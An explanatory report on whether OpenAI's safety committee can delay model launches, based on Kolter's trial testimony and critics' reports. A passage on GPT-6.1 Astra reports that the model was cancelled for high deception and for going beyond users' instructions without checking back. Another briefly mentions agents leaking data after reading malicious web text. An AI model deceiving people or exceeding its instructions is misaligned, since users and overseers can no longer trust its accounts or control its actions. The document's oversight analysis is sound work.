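The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and had held up other models by asking for more information. The public does not know which models these were. Of the delays examined below, only that of OpenAI's open-weight model in summer 2025 could be one of the two requested delays, and no public evidence links the committee to it.

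### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's turn towards profit. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the trial transcript (volume 11, 12 May 2026, pp. 2169–70) as saying there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had wanted more data before its final review, and that this "wound up actually causing a delay of the model as well". He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

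Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported the two requests under a headline that the committee had "formally delayed" releases. Kolter's wording was more cautious because he described requests, which the company could in principle refuse. But his "as well" implies that the formal requests also caused delays, and it would be odd to report no pushback if the company had ignored them.

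Kolter's testimony is strong evidence that the requests happened. He was under oath and had chaired the committee for all but its first few months. He did have a reason to make the committee sound effective, because OpenAI was defending itself against the accusation that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. That might have influenced his remark about pushback, but he is unlikely to have invented two formal decisions that his fellow directors would have known about.

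Informal delays may be more revealing than formal ones. If a request for data could hold up a model, then the company was waiting for the committee to finish its review at least some of the time, although no published rule requires this. The committee could then slow a launch without formally objecting.

Six months before the trial, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). His refusal does not show whether the committee had done either.

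### What the testimony leaves out

The two formal requests probably date from the 20 months between 15 September 2024, when the board set out the committee's authority in writing, and Kolter's testimony. OpenAI published system cards for at least ten launches in that time, from the full o1 to GPT-5.3-Codex. If the committee reviewed only those launches, two requests would be a substantial share. But it may have reviewed many more, and a model it delayed may never have been released.

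The length of the delays matters as much as their number. A two-day delay requested so that staff could finish a test would show that the committee was paying attention, while a two-month delay would show that it could impose a significant commercial cost. Kolter's published testimony is consistent with delays of either length.

The reasons are also unknown, and the models were not necessarily close to a dangerous threshold. In the Associated Press interview, Kolter described a much wider remit than the Preparedness Framework covers. He mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), agents that leak data after reading malicious text online, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. Any of these could have led to a request.

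It is also unclear whether the company had to comply. The committee could back a request made after the October 2025 restructuring with its power to halt a release, but an earlier request would have rested on the board's written consent. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, which suggests the date may matter little. But he spoke of requesting delays both in that interview and in court, and there is no public example of the committee ordering one.

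### Which models could they have been?

Several OpenAI models have come out late, in stages or not at all, but the date of the testimony rules out most of them.

| Model | What happened | Public reason | Could it be one of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | OpenAI postponed it in July 2025 and released it in August | More safety tests | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI restricted the preview in 2026 | A request from the US government | No, it came after the testimony |
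| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release in August 2026 | Critical cybersecurity capability | No, it came after the testimony |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 | Deception and exceeding its instructions | No, it came after the testimony |

The best candidate is the delay of OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. Sam Altman wrote on X on 11 July 2025 that OpenAI was postponing the launch, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that a company cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. A careful committee would have had good reason to ask for more time, but Altman presented the decision as the company's. His explanation is consistent with a formal request from the committee, an informal question from it, or a proposal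 from staff.

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model over security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. The model was probably GPT-5.6. Staggering a release means giving some customers access before others, so it doesn't necessarily delay the first launch. The committee may have supported the restriction, but the request came from outside OpenAI.

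A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" of GPT-6 Astra. By August 2026, therefore, a late launch alone did not show whether the view of OpenAI's staff, its leadership, the committee or the government had prevailed.

Both formal requests may concern models that nobody outside the company knew were late. Outsiders can detect a delay only if OpenAI has announced a release date or a journalist has discovered it.

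### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of OpenAI holding back a finished model for safety reasons, though it came too late to be one of Kolter's two cases. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had scrapped the release, planned for October. OpenAI confirmed it the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

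Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called this a potentially dangerous combination. A model that exceeds its instructions does more harm if it also misleads people about what it has done.

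Jackson reported that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on these failings. This version will not come out, but the decision may turn out to be a long delay for the base model.

The decision was still bad for OpenAI's business. The company was about to hold DevDay, its event for developers, and some users were promising to switch to its rival Anthropic. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the model sound powerful, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

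Jain did not mention the committee in the explanation that Ray and Jackson reported, and Jackson described the cancellation as OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision". The committee could have asked for the cancellation, or agreed with a decision that leadership had already made. Leadership may also have dropped the model before the committee's final review, in which case no veto was needed. Without an account of who first objected, the episode is evidence that OpenAI will stop a launch, but hardly any evidence about the committee's role.

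Several outside experts responded by asking for the kind of oversight the committee is meant to provide. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to establish how companies make such decisions, which he thought should not depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision and said the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

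The committee partly addresses Barez's concern, because its powers rest on agreements with two attorneys general as well as on OpenAI's goodwill. But Barez also wants outsiders to be able to tell how a decision was made, which they cannot do for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jackson's objection would still apply if the committee had made the decision. He argued that no private company should decide whether its own potentially dangerous model is safe to release, because competitors may be less careful and the financial pressure to launch is strong. The committee is independent of the company's management, but the nonprofit it belongs to would lose money if a delay hurt the company. Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake in the business at close to $200 billion.

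### How strong is the check?

Not For Private Gain found Kolter's testimony encouraging but doubted, in its September 2026 report, that the committee has the means to oversee a company of OpenAI's size. People at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, wrote the report.

Not For Private Gain's main concern is staff. It found no public evidence that anyone works for the nonprofit full-time on overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations, and as of early September it had no chief executive. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost. Not For Private Gain rated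 OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point.

Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. The committee depends on these people for information, even though it oversees their work. This is normal for a board committee, which does not need to repeat every test. Kolter's account suggests that the committee can be effective by asking for more data and waiting for it, which takes few staff. But somebody has to notice that data are missing, and this is hard to do part-time when a new model arrives every few weeks.

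Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and a co-author of the September report, had raised the same issue when the restructuring was announced. He told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff and play a robust role, but that the commitments might be "just the words on paper". The testimony shows that the commitments are more than words, but there is still no sign that the committee has hired the staff he hoped for.

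Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the nonprofit's duty of oversight. That may read too much into an answer to a question about research, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit's job is not to do safety research. Taylor's description is still strange, because the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's launches.

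The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. In early September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman therefore sat on both the committee and the board of the business it oversees. Directors who know the business well may ask better questions, and in safety decisions they may consider only the mission. But they also have to consider revenue and competition when they meet as the company's board, and a launch date affects both.

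D'Angelo has a further conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and he is the only one of them on the committee. His company Quora runs Poe, a major OpenAI customer, so a late model could affect his own business. This does not show that he has ever opposed a delay, and Kolter's remark about pushback does not suggest a dispute.

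The committee's contractual rights are also hard to assess because, as Not For Private Gain noted, OpenAI has not disclosed whether the promised approval right is still in force. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm that the committee's rights will survive. A listed company would face more pressure over a missed launch, so the terms may soon matter more.

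Leadership may have accepted the committee's requests without pushback because it respects the committee. It is equally possible that the committee has asked only for short delays that leadership was happy to accept. There is no public evidence that the committee has imposed a long delay on an important model that leadership wanted to release, which would be a harder test of its power. Power over launches also does little about dangers during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

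On this evidence, the committee is a real check on the timing of launches, but it is much less certain that it could stop one against determined opposition.

### The October 2026 deadlines

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who, like the committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not done so when Not For Private Gain published its report. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

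Paul Christiano's appointment later in September appears to meet the requirement, since he is only an observer on the company's board. Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano's experience and technical judgement would strengthen the committee's work. The appointment answers part of the criticism, whether or not OpenAI intended it as a reply. Two of the committee's five members now have no seat on the company's board, but the other three still serve on both boards, and a new director is not a substitute for dedicated staff.

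The agreements also require the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether one has since.

Even a report published on time might not mention the committee, since the requirement concerns the mission in general. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and how the committee had delayed releases or required safeguards. It also asked how much funding and staff the committee had, what the committee knew about the failures that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

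Some of this information could help attackers or competitors, and staff may speak more frankly to a committee if its discussions stay private. But Kolter has already given the number of formal requests in open court, and OpenAI could publish that number every year, along with the length of each delay and whether it complied.
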